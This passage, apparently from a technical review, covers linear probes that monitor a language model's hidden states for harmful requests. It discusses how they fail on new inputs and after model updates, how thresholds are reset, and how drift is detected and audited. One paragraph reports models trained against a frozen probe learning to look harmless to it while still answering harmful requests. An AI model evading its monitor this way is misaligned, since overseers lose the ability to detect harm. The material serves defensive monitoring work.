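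With whole families of scenarios held out, the best AUROC for each backbone was 0.875 for Qwen3-32B, 0.840 for Gemma3-27B and 0.756 for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The team picked these figures from many layers after seeing the results, so they may be too high. Even so, they show that the probes rank some cases in the wrong order, which a new threshold can't fix.

A separate test, without held-out families, isolated the threshold problem. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of acceptable inputs that the probe lets through. At one layer of Qwen, AUROC was 1.000 but balanced accuracy was 0.500, the same as flagging everything or nothing. The team kept the weights and chose a new threshold using 12 scenarios, each in an allowed and a blocked version. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.972 on the other scenarios. In similar tests, it rose from 0.500 to 1.000 for Gemma and from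 0.521 to 0.924 for Mistral. Replacing the backbone can also leave the threshold in the wrong place.

Recalibration helps less when harmful and harmless requests are about the same subject. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, where their AUROC was at least 0.996. AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, where only one request in each pair was harmful. At the original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

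Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, but the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. However, a harmless request about malware could score higher than a harmful request about something else, so a single threshold for all topics would misclassify some requests.

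A change in inputs can both make a probe's threshold unsuitable and weaken the probe's ability to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. Lowering the threshold would catch more, but AUROC was also lower on OR-Bench, so the false-positive rate would rise faster than it did on XSTest. A deployer can tell the two problems apart by labelling a modest set of new inputs and checking whether any threshold gives acceptable error rates on them.

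### Does the model fail to represent harm?

A probe may fail even when the backbone has a general representation of harm. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking three of their models whether prompts were safe. The models were between 96.5% and 100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, including the harmful datasets on which the probes' accuracy had collapsed. The team concluded that the probes had not captured knowledge present in the models.

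That is probably right for these datasets. But a model may work out whether a request is harmful only when someone asks it to, in which case the information might not be in its hidden states during an ordinary conversation. The models also didn't have to classify the altered prompts that had fooled the probes, such as the one about making bread.

Schwarz provides more direct evidence. New probes he trained on labelled pairs recovered the distinction in all three models he tested, without any question to prompt it. The hidden states apparently contained better features than the ones the original probes used. But language models wrote the pairs, so the new probes may instead have picked up some regularity in how the harmful halves were written.

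A probe may also lose accuracy because of where it reads the model's hidden state. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message, and took the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the reply to the user doesn't change. They trained on 12 of 13 datasets and tested on the remaining one, holding out each dataset in turn.

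On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to label the message malicious or benign raised average AUROC by 3.8 points. Asking for the meaningless labels A or B raised it by 3.6 points, while adding an unrelated fact about the ocean had almost no effect. The gain was up to 3.2 points on Gemma-4-12B and about one point on Qwen3.5-9B, where AUROC was already close to the maximum. So a better reading position recovers some of the lost accuracy without changing the model's weights. Because the meaningless labels worked nearly as well, the result doesn't show that the probe had found a concept of harm, and David and Fomin don't claim that it had.

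A successful probe can also mislead, because it may detect that a request breaks the rules when the model won't act on that information. Chen and colleagues found cases where a model correctly judged that an action should be blocked, then preferred it anyway when choosing what to do. They also found a direction in the hidden states that pushed the model's verdict strongly towards blocking. Adding this direction while the model was choosing an action had only 1.0% to 3.6% of the effect of adding one derived from the choice itself.

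## What happens to a probe when the model beneath it is updated?

When a deployer updates the underlying model, the same request produces a different hidden state, which the probe's old weights and threshold may no longer fit. The probe often still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones fairly well, but at its old threshold it may flag many times more harmless requests than before or miss most of the harmful ones.

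### Same text, different hidden state

An update changes the weights that a model's layers use to compute hidden states, and a change in an early layer affects every layer after it. Ordinary training scores only the text a model produces, so it doesn't keep the hidden states the same. Two versions of a model can give the same answer from quite different hidden states.

The toy probe described earlier had w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. It gave the hidden state (2, −1) a total of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. Suppose the same request produces the hidden state (1.2, −1.4) after an update. The total is now 1.8 − 0.7 − 1 = 0.1, and the probability is 0.52. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe would have flagged the request before the update but not after.

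If an update moves a hidden state by a vector d, the total changes by w·d. Even a long movement at right angles to w has no effect on the total, while a short one along w can change the decision. If the hidden state of every text moves by the same d, only the threshold is wrong, as with the new prompt format described earlier. If d varies between texts, their ranking can change too.

### Fine-tuning does more damage than quantisation

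How much ranking accuracy a probe loses depends heavily on the kind of update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of the same models.

Some of the updates quantised the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The others fine-tuned it, continuing its training on new data. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Developers can merge these matrices into the weights afterwards, or train them on top of a quantised model, which is called QLoRA. The fine-tuning data taught general instruction-following, safe refusals or the removal of personal information.

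With four kinds of probe, six layers and five training samples for each probe, there were 2,520 comparisons.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share losing at least 0.05 | Share ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
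| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the LoRA matrices made almost no difference, so the damage to the probe comes from what the model learned rather than how the deployer runs it. QLoRA did the most damage, although NF4 quantisation did little by itself. Duan suggests that quantisation barely moves hidden states because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, a constraint that fine-tuning doesn't have.

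Probes for personal information went stale most often, losing at least 0.05 of AUROC in 57% of comparisons. The same loss occurred in 36% of comparisons for harmfulness probes, 21% for probes that detect high-stakes situations, and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. The probes for personal information were also the weakest before any update, with a median AUROC of 0.848, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates specifically changed how the model handled personal information. The high-stakes examples came from synthetic templates, so the 21% figure is less informative about real traffic.

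The last group's stability may not generalise. Duan trained those probes on XSTest, and they lost a median of 0.005 across all the updates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a few hundred examples of refusals. Their ordinary probes lost an average of 0.048 to 0.081. Duan's median includes quantisation, which explains part of the gap, but the fine-tuning data probably matters too.

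A small loss of AUROC can also accompany a larger loss of recall. Duan's harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. This recall comparison requires a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the updated model, and the old threshold may give a different rate.

### The old threshold on a new model

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when a deployer updates the model but keeps the old probe and threshold. They trained linear probes on public safety datasets and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to the next version of the model. They tested 16 public updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, making 18 comparisons.

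Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the false-positive rate the most, from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Yet AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. It changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, and none of the probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

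An update can also make a probe miss more of what it should flag. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former value. A deployer who judged the probe by complaints about false alarms would think it had improved.

It is harder to estimate how often this happens. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group. But most of those updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one, and few deployers would make that change while a probe is in use. The second group is closer to ordinary practice, since most of its updates were from one instruction-tuned model to another or between late stages of training. In that group, the rate at least doubled in two of the nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

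The team also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update can't fully explain the gap. In three of the nine later updates, the text surrounding the user's message changed along with the weights. When Shire and Kim used the hidden state at the end of the prompt instead of an average over tokens, and selected new layers, two false-positive rates at least halved and none doubled. A result for one probe design may therefore not predict how the same update affects another.

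### Why AUROC can miss the problem

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts, before the sigmoid, follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. Harmful prompts have the same spread but a mean of 2. An update now raises every score by 1.3, so the threshold is only 1.026 standard deviations above the new harmless mean. The false-positive rate is

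1 − Φ(2.326 − 1.3) = 1 − Φ(1.026) ≈ 15%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Adding 1.3 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.92. The invented numbers come fairly close to what happened with Mistral:

| | Example before | Example after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 15.2% | 1.0% | 15.1% |
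| Recall | 37% | 83% | 39.6% | 79.1% |
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.917 | 0.911 |

Recall rose because the shift also pushed more harmful prompts over the threshold. The probe was no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, and a deployer could have got much the same result by lowering the threshold on the old model.

Updates can change the spread of scores as well as the average. If the mean score of harmless prompts stayed at 0 but the standard deviation grew to 1.5, the old threshold would be 1.55 standard deviations above the mean and would flag 6% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tested how much of the change in the false-positive rate comes from changes in the mean and standard deviation. They adjusted the old scores of harmless prompts to match the new mean and standard deviation. This reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63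 comparisons at various layers, against 73.0% when they adjusted the mean alone.

Many of those rates had barely moved, which makes a close match easier. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, adjusting both quantities worked for 77% and adjusting the mean alone worked for 41%. The method needs scores from the updated model, so you can use it to explain the change but not to forecast it.

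### A small update can have a large effect

Shire and Kim tested which kinds of fine-tuning disturb a probe by training Mistral-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, or on one of two safety datasets. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target for Alpaca and 21 times for PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the safety datasets. The other safety dataset had a similar effect, but some of its training conversations contained prompts from the test.

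The direction in which the hidden states moved helps explain the contrast. At one layer, the average hidden state of harmless prompts moved 51 units after training on PKU-SafeRLHF and 29 after training on Alpaca (with each number in the hidden state measured in standard deviations). Both movements were nearly at right angles to the probe's direction. The cosine was 0.041 for PKU-SafeRLHF, so about 2.1 of the 51 units were along the probe's direction. For Alpaca, the cosine was −0.0013, which gives about −0.04 units. The safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, though each dataset had only one training run.

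A company whose norms are changing may fine-tune the chatbot itself to follow a new rule. Teaching the chatbot to refuse nudification requests, for example, could change the probe's error rate on unrelated subjects.

The damage to the probe was greatest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 or 400, so the amount of training was a poor guide to it. Checking that the old and new hidden states look alike is not enough either. Between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of similarity stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer tested, but the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

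The probe's confidence can also be misleading. Sahoo and colleagues (2026), whose work Shire and Kim summarise, simulated drift in the vectors used by a toxicity classifier. The classifier's AUROC fell to chance while its confidence stayed high. This can happen because the sigmoid turns any total far from zero into a probability near 0 or 1, whether or not the answer is right. If drift moves a harmless request's total from −4 to 4, the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.98, and the probe is now wrong but as confident as before.

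### Re-setting the threshold

The easiest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. The deployer needs no new labels if it kept the text of the prompts and not just their old scores. In Shire and Kim's first group of nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

These figures are averages over 1,000 random splits of the data, but a deployer resets the threshold only once. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold falls near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can move it. Sampling error could easily make the true rate 0.7% or 1.3%. Storing more prompts would reduce this error.

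The new threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the Mistral update, recall at the new threshold was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update, because the updated model's scores separated the two classes slightly less well. In the other comparisons, recall stayed close to its old value or rose.

The stored prompts also have to resemble current harmless traffic and be harmless by the current standard. If a new rule forbids some of the highest-scoring ones, the deployer should remove them before setting the new threshold, or it will be too high. All of these repairs depend on reference data the deployer can trust.

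A deployer without stored prompts might use unlabelled live traffic to set the new threshold. If the old threshold flagged the top 2% of requests, the new one could do the same. This gave nearly the right false-positive rate when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. But when the harmful share rose to 5%, recall fell to between 20% and 32%, because the extra harmful requests filled the top of the ranking and pushed the threshold higher.

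### Correcting the hidden states

Before applying w, Shire and Kim's probes standardise each number in the hidden state by subtracting a stored mean and dividing by a stored standard deviation. Restandardisation recalculates these means and standard deviations on the updated model without changing w, b or the threshold. It can correct a shift or a change of scale in each number, but not a rotation that mixes the numbers.

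The prompts used to recalculate a probe's statistics must have the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as its original training data. When the team recalculated the statistics on the training data, which was half harmful and half harmless, the false-positive rate was between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. When they used live traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rate was 5 to 24 times its target, which in eight of nine comparisons was worse than not recalculating at all.

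In the normal-distribution example, harmless prompts had a mean score of 0 and harmful prompts had a mean score of 2, so a balanced set has a mean score of 1. Recalculating the mean on harmless prompts alone lowers the reference point by 1 and raises every score by 1. The old threshold of 2.326 would then flag about 9% of harmless prompts, even if the update had changed nothing.

Realignment goes further and tries to translate new hidden states into the old model's coordinates. The deployer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both backbones and fits a matrix A to bring A·h_new as close as possible to h_old. The old probe then takes A·h_new as input. This requires access to the old backbone or hidden states saved from it.

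Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. The probe needed repair in 111 of them, and realignment succeeded every time. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. But the privacy probes returned to about their original level. They had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Deliberately mismatching the prompts made accuracy much worse, so the method depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

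Realignment is less dependable for the threshold. Shire and Kim fitted the matrix A in two ways, each in 27 cases. Ridge regression, which discourages large entries in A, left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. The Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections, did so in 13. A deployer who realigns a probe should therefore measure its false-positive rate again and probably reset the threshold.

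### Describing a text by its distance from others

The repairs above are meant to recover an old coordinate system. Bakker and Louizos avoid relying directly on a coordinate system by using relative representations, an idea from Moschella and colleagues (2023). They choose several hundred texts as anchors and run them through the model. They then describe any other text by the angle between its hidden state and each anchor's hidden state, and train the probe on these angles. With 300 anchors, the probe has 300 inputs, whatever the size of the model's hidden states.

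Suppose a text's hidden state points at 30 degrees and two anchors point at 0 and 90 degrees. The text's new coordinates are its angles to the anchors, (30, 60). If an update rotates everything by 25 degrees, the text points at 55 degrees and the anchors at 25 and 115, so the coordinates are still (30, 60). An ordinary probe would receive a different vector because it reads the hidden state directly.

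In this example, the deployer has to run the anchors through the updated model, because comparing the new text with the old anchors would give (55, 35). But recomputing the anchors didn't reliably help when Bakker and Louizos tested it on fine-tuned models. For one update to Qwen2.5-3B, it increased the drop in AUROC from 0.036 to 0.065. Their best results came from probes that kept the original anchor vectors, so cancelling out a shared rotation can't be the main reason for those results.

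The anchored probes combined hidden states from six layers before measuring the angles. After fine-tuning on refusals, their AUROC fell by 0.033 to 0.042 on Qwen2.5-3B, while that of ordinary probes fell by 0.080 to 0.098. On Qwen2.5-7B, the drops were 0.001 to 0.012 for anchored probes and 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary ones. Anchored probes that used a single layer did worse than ordinary probes on the 7B model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers, but the comparison did not include an ordinary probe that used all six layers at once.

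Anchors are most useful when the deployer switches to an unrelated model. Ordinary probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the models' hidden states have the same number of dimensions. Anchored probes for unsafe replies transferred much better among six models. Their average AUROC after transfer was 0.864 on BeaverTails and 0.836 on Toxic-chat, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the model they were tested on.

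Results outside that group varied widely. On Toxic-chat, AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B but 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate also fell more than one would expect from the AUROC figures. An anchored probe might be a reasonable stopgap while a deployer prepares a new one, but the deployer would need to test the anchored probe on the new backbone first.

### Refitting the probe

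A deployer with labelled examples can run them through the updated model and train a new w and b. This works even if the new hidden states have a different number of dimensions. Across 42 of Duan's comparisons, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the old ones had lost, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information about harm without destroying it.

Refitting a probe helps less when it already ranks examples well. In Shire and Kim's tests, refitting typically changed AUROC by less than 0.01, and resetting the threshold would have fixed most of the problem with much less work. A refitted probe also needs a new threshold, and it will relearn an old norm if the stored labels reflect one.

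An old probe's scores are especially misleading after an update that trained the model to lower them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a 2026 paper, describes experiments in which developers fine-tuned language models to lower a probe's harmfulness score. When the developers left the probe unchanged, the models soon learned to produce hidden states that it classified as harmless, while still answering many harmful requests. When the developers kept updating the probe on the changing model's hidden states, harmful behaviour fell substantially, but many replies became garbled.

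The team then trained new linear probes on the models from the second procedure, in which each model was trained against a probe that was updated along with it. The new probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 measured on the original models. Harmfulness therefore remained detectable in the hidden states, but the tests used new examples from the same source as the training data, so the probes could do worse on other traffic.

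## How can an operator tell that a probe is out of date?

A probe scores every request, correctly or not, so its output doesn't show the operator that accuracy has dropped. The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of recent requests and count the probe's mistakes. Labeling is slow and expensive, so researchers have also built monitors that work without labels. These can detect a large change in the requests within a few dozen messages, but they can't detect a change in norms if the requests stay the same.

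### Comparing new scores with old ones

The simplest label-free monitor checks whether a classifier's recent scores look like its earlier ones. Leong (2026) tested one in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The deployer stores a batch of scores, say 100, from a period when the classifier was working well. This reference window stays fixed, because adding recent scores would make a gradual change part of the reference. The monitor also keeps a sliding window of the latest 100 scores, which it updates with each request.

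After each request, the monitor computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the two windows. For any cut-off c, let F_ref(c) be the share of reference scores at or below c, and F_new(c) the same share for recent scores. The distance is the largest gap at any cut-off:

D = max |F_new(c) − F_ref(c)|

Suppose 90 of the 100 reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 65 of the 100 recent ones are. The gap at that cut-off is 0.25, and if no other cut-off has a larger gap, D is 0.25.

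The deployer then needs a threshold for D. For two sets of 100 scores from the same distribution, D exceeds about 0.19 only 5% of the time. But the monitor makes a new comparison with every request, so D has hundreds of chances to exceed 0.19 by luck. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 unchanging streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm at the 97th percentile of those maxima. In one experiment, a threshold calibrated on unchanged data was 0.292. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which describes a monitor for language models that make decisions, also uses simulation to set its alarms, so that at most 5% of unchanged streams trigger one.

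A score reduces the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to one, so the requests can change while the scores look the same. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs shifts like this for a related family of tests. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the problem by comparing hidden states directly, using a similarity function that equals 1 for identical states and approaches 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the recent window, plus the average within the reference window, minus twice the average between the two. If these averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the squared MMD is 0.2, whereas it would be near 0 for two windows from the same distribution. MMD detected all 120 shifts in Leong's tests, but its false-alarm rate reached 10% for one classifier. For a probe, it would also react to changes that don't affect the score, such as movement at right angles to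 w.

Sequential betting tests deal with the problem of repeated comparisons. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) explains them as a fair game played with toy money. The monitor starts with one unit and bets on each new score s, multiplying its wealth by 1 + λ(s − μ), where μ is the average reference score and λ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, an alarm set for when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever going off, however long the monitor runs. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 1, each score of 0.4 would multiply the wealth by 1.3, so 12 in a row would set off the alarm. The guarantee requires the true value of μ. When Leong estimated it from 500 scores, false-alarm rates in simulation rose from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%.

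Some betting tests rank each new score among all the earlier ones, so as scores from after a change accumulate, later ones gradually look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) discusses a version that avoids this by using a fixed reference set, as the KS monitor does. Betting tests aren't necessarily faster than the KS monitor. With the same 500 reference scores, Leong's KS monitor detected a shift after an average of 27.5 requests, and the betting test after 35.7.

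### How well do these alarms work?

Leong's main experiment applied the KS monitor to four safety classifiers: two small text classifiers with 86 million parameters each, and the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The monitor uses only the scores, so it could run on a probe's scores in the same way, although none of these four is a probe. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other sources, including rephrased harmful prompts, prompts rewritten in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), and known jailbreaks.

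The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted a detection only if the first alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream with no change. 694 runs, or 86.8%, met this standard, and the other 106 failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100, detection took an average of 39.7 requests, by which time about 40% of the window came from the new source.

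The detection delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of change. The monitor took 28 requests to detect rephrased prompts with DeBERTa, one of the small classifiers, and 86 with ShieldGemma. An operator would therefore need to test the monitor on their own probe.

Most real changes affect only part of the traffic. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the KS monitor reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of requests came from the new source. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total crosses a threshold, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 requests. However, on more varied harmless traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in another.

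Varied traffic also caused false alarms in the KS monitor. When Leong ran DeBERTa on harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong didn't repeat this test on the other classifiers, but the result suggests that a deployer should calibrate on its own users' requests instead of a public dataset.

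Leong stresses that the main experiment measured detection of changed scores, not lost accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that gave every harmful prompt a high score would have set off the alarm without making a mistake. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none mattered in practice. An alarm is a reason to label some recent requests, but it doesn't by itself justify retraining. A backbone update can also set off an alarm, but then the deployer already knows what changed.

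### Trying to repair a classifier without labels

Leong also tried using conformal prediction to adapt the classifiers after an alarm. With this method, a classifier can output "safe", "unsafe" or, when the case is unclear, both labels. The developers use old labelled examples to set a threshold so that the output includes the correct label 90% of the time. This percentage, called coverage, holds only if new requests resemble the old ones. When they don't, a weighted version gives more weight to the old examples that look most like the new traffic. It identifies them using a second classifier trained to tell old embeddings (internal vectors, like hidden states) from new ones.

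This step failed for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and with only a few hundred examples the second classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It treated every old example as completely unlike the new traffic, so they all got the same minimum weight and the weighting had almost no effect. On rephrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell by 71.5 percentage points, and the weighted method recovered 1.5 of those points.

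Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers first raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure how compression affected coverage for the other kinds of change. Weighting also assumes that the old labels are still right, so after a norm change it would adapt the classifier to outdated answers.

### Why a change of norm sets off no alarm

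If only the norm changes, users send the same mix of requests as before, and each request produces the same hidden state and probe score. The correct label changes for some requests, but a monitor that doesn't use labels can't detect this.

Any label-free test uses a sequence of requests, hidden states and scores to decide whether to raise an alarm. The probability of an alarm depends only on the distribution of that sequence, which the norm change hasn't altered. A test that raises a false alarm in 5% of months when nothing changes will therefore also raise an alarm in 5% of months after the norm changes. A larger sample or a better statistic can't improve on this, and neither can labels collected before the change, since they are the same whichever norm applies now.

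For example, suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, and 500 of them are about growing cannabis at home. The probe correctly flags all 500 while this is illegal. The day after legalisation, all 500 flags are wrong, but the distribution of the probe's scores hasn't changed.

Solozobov demonstrated this blind spot with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years through Lending Club, a US lending company. In one test, the relationship between borrowers' details and the outcome changed but the details themselves did not. Four label-free monitors, which tracked measures such as the distribution of scores and the model's confidence, showed exactly zero change in every period. The test illustrates the argument but adds little evidence for it, because changing the labels can't alter a number computed without them.

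The argument applies only when the inputs stay the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that label-free methods can detect a change that affects the inputs as well as the labels. For instance, a wave of questions from first-time growers after legalisation could raise the KS distance. But a television series about cannabis growers could prompt the same wave where growing is still illegal. The alarm would be the same in both cases, so someone would still have to find out whether the norm had changed.

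### Signals from outside the probe

A norm change can still show up in data that a score monitor doesn't use. People whom the chatbot wrongly refuses may appeal, rephrase the question several times or stop using the service. If appeals about cannabis questions rise after legalisation, a reviewer has good reason to check the rule. Appeals are a kind of label, because each one records a person's judgment that the decision was wrong.

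Appeals are more likely to reveal that a norm has relaxed than that a new prohibition has emerged. Someone who asks for a fake nude of a colleague and gets it has no reason to complain, and the colleague may never find out which chatbot made it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a similar problem at Pinterest, where some users don't report forbidden content because they were looking for it. Across Pinterest's policies, the share of views that went to forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

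A revised written policy is the clearest sign that a probe is out of date, because the deployer can immediately check how the probe scores requests that the new wording covers. But written rules often change later than the norms do, and until they change, the deployer has to rely on fresh labels.

### How many labels does an audit need?

In an audit, reviewers label a random sample of recent requests by the current standard and count how many the probe got wrong. Suppose the error rate used to be p₀ = 5%, and the deployer wants to know if it has risen to p₁ = 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. In a one-sided test, these choices correspond to normal-distribution values of 1.645 and 0.842. The required number of labels is approximately

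n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The square roots are 0.218 and 0.271, so the numerator is about 0.587. Dividing by 0.03 gives 19.56, and squaring that gives about 383 labels. The deployer would expect about 19 errors in the sample at the old rate and 31 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 27 or more. Smaller rises need far more labels:

| Rise in error rate | Random labels needed |
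|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 |
| 5% to 8% | 383 |
| 5% to 6% | about 3,120 |
| 5% to 5.5% | about 12,100 |

The last row roughly matches the cannabis case, where the affected requests make up 0.5% of traffic. If the deployer already suspected a problem with that subject, sampling only requests about it would take far fewer labels. The table also assumes that the deployer knows the old error rate exactly. If the deployer has to estimate that rate from an earlier audit of the same size, detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 834 labels in each audit.

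Repeating the audit makes a false alarm more likely, just as checking D after every request does. A deployer that ran the 383-label test every week for a year would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, even if accuracy never changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents sequential tests that control the false-alarm rate under continuous monitoring. Because these tests use labels, they can raise an alarm when errors increase but not when the inputs change harmlessly.

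An operator can save labels by waiting for an alarm that needs few or none and then asking reviewers to confirm it, similar to the approach in *Request-and-Reverify* (2018). But if the first alarm uses no labels, a pure norm change will trigger the review only by accident, so some audits have to run on a schedule even when no alarm has gone off.

Language models can provide cheaper labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with labels from a model. In tests on question-answering tasks, this combination raised alarms sooner, and the improvement was greater when the labelling model was more accurate. Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labels, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

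The labelling model's mistakes can distort the measured rate of violations, especially when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of content breaks a rule, and the model catches 90% of the violations but also wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content. The measured rate is then 0.09% + 0.1% = 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. Dobi and colleagues check the model against expert labels and correct the estimate when false positives become too large a share of it.

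Human and machine labellers also need the current policy. If they follow last year's instructions, they will agree with an outdated probe, and the audit will show no problem. Pinterest records which policy and prompt versions produced each label, and sometimes relabels older samples to compare results over time.

### Why auditing flagged requests isn't enough

Auditing only the requests that the probe flagged will usually miss a new prohibition, though many deployers will be tempted to do this because reviewers may already be looking at those requests. A probe trained when a request was acceptable tends to give it a low score, so the request never reaches the reviewers. The audit can reveal that a norm has relaxed, since the newly permitted cannabis questions are among the flagged requests.

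Suppose the probe flags 1,000 of 100,000 requests, and a new rule forbids 500 that it was trained to allow. If the probe lets all 500 through, reviewers could check every flagged request and find the same number of errors as before. A random sample of 383 requests from all the traffic would contain about two of the 500, which is too few to measure the problem, though an alert reviewer might notice it.

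Pinterest randomly samples content for review, giving every item some chance of selection but favoring those with many views or a high risk score. To keep its estimates unbiased, it gives more weight to items that were less likely to be chosen. For example, if a deployer sampled 1 in 10 flagged requests and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, each error in the first group would count as 10 and each in the second as 1,000. Across three policy areas, using risk scores in the sampling made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples.

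Using risk scores to choose which requests to sample helps less when the scores come from an out-of-date model. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, severely degrading the scores left the estimate almost unbiased but made its confidence interval 63% wider. After a new prohibition, a deployer could instead sample more heavily from requests that match it, such as those asking to remove clothing from a photo. The deployer would still need to sample some of the other requests, because a keyword search will miss those phrased in unexpected ways.

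## How can a probe learn new cases without forgetting old ones?

Once an audit has found a probe's mistakes, the deployer has some newly labelled requests to train it on. Training on those alone can undo what the probe learned earlier. The simplest precaution is to keep all the old examples and refit the probe on everything, which takes little computation because the probe is so small. A deployer that can't keep the old examples can use continual learning instead. For one kind of linear probe, one such method gives the same weights as refitting on all the data.

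### How a two-feature probe forgets

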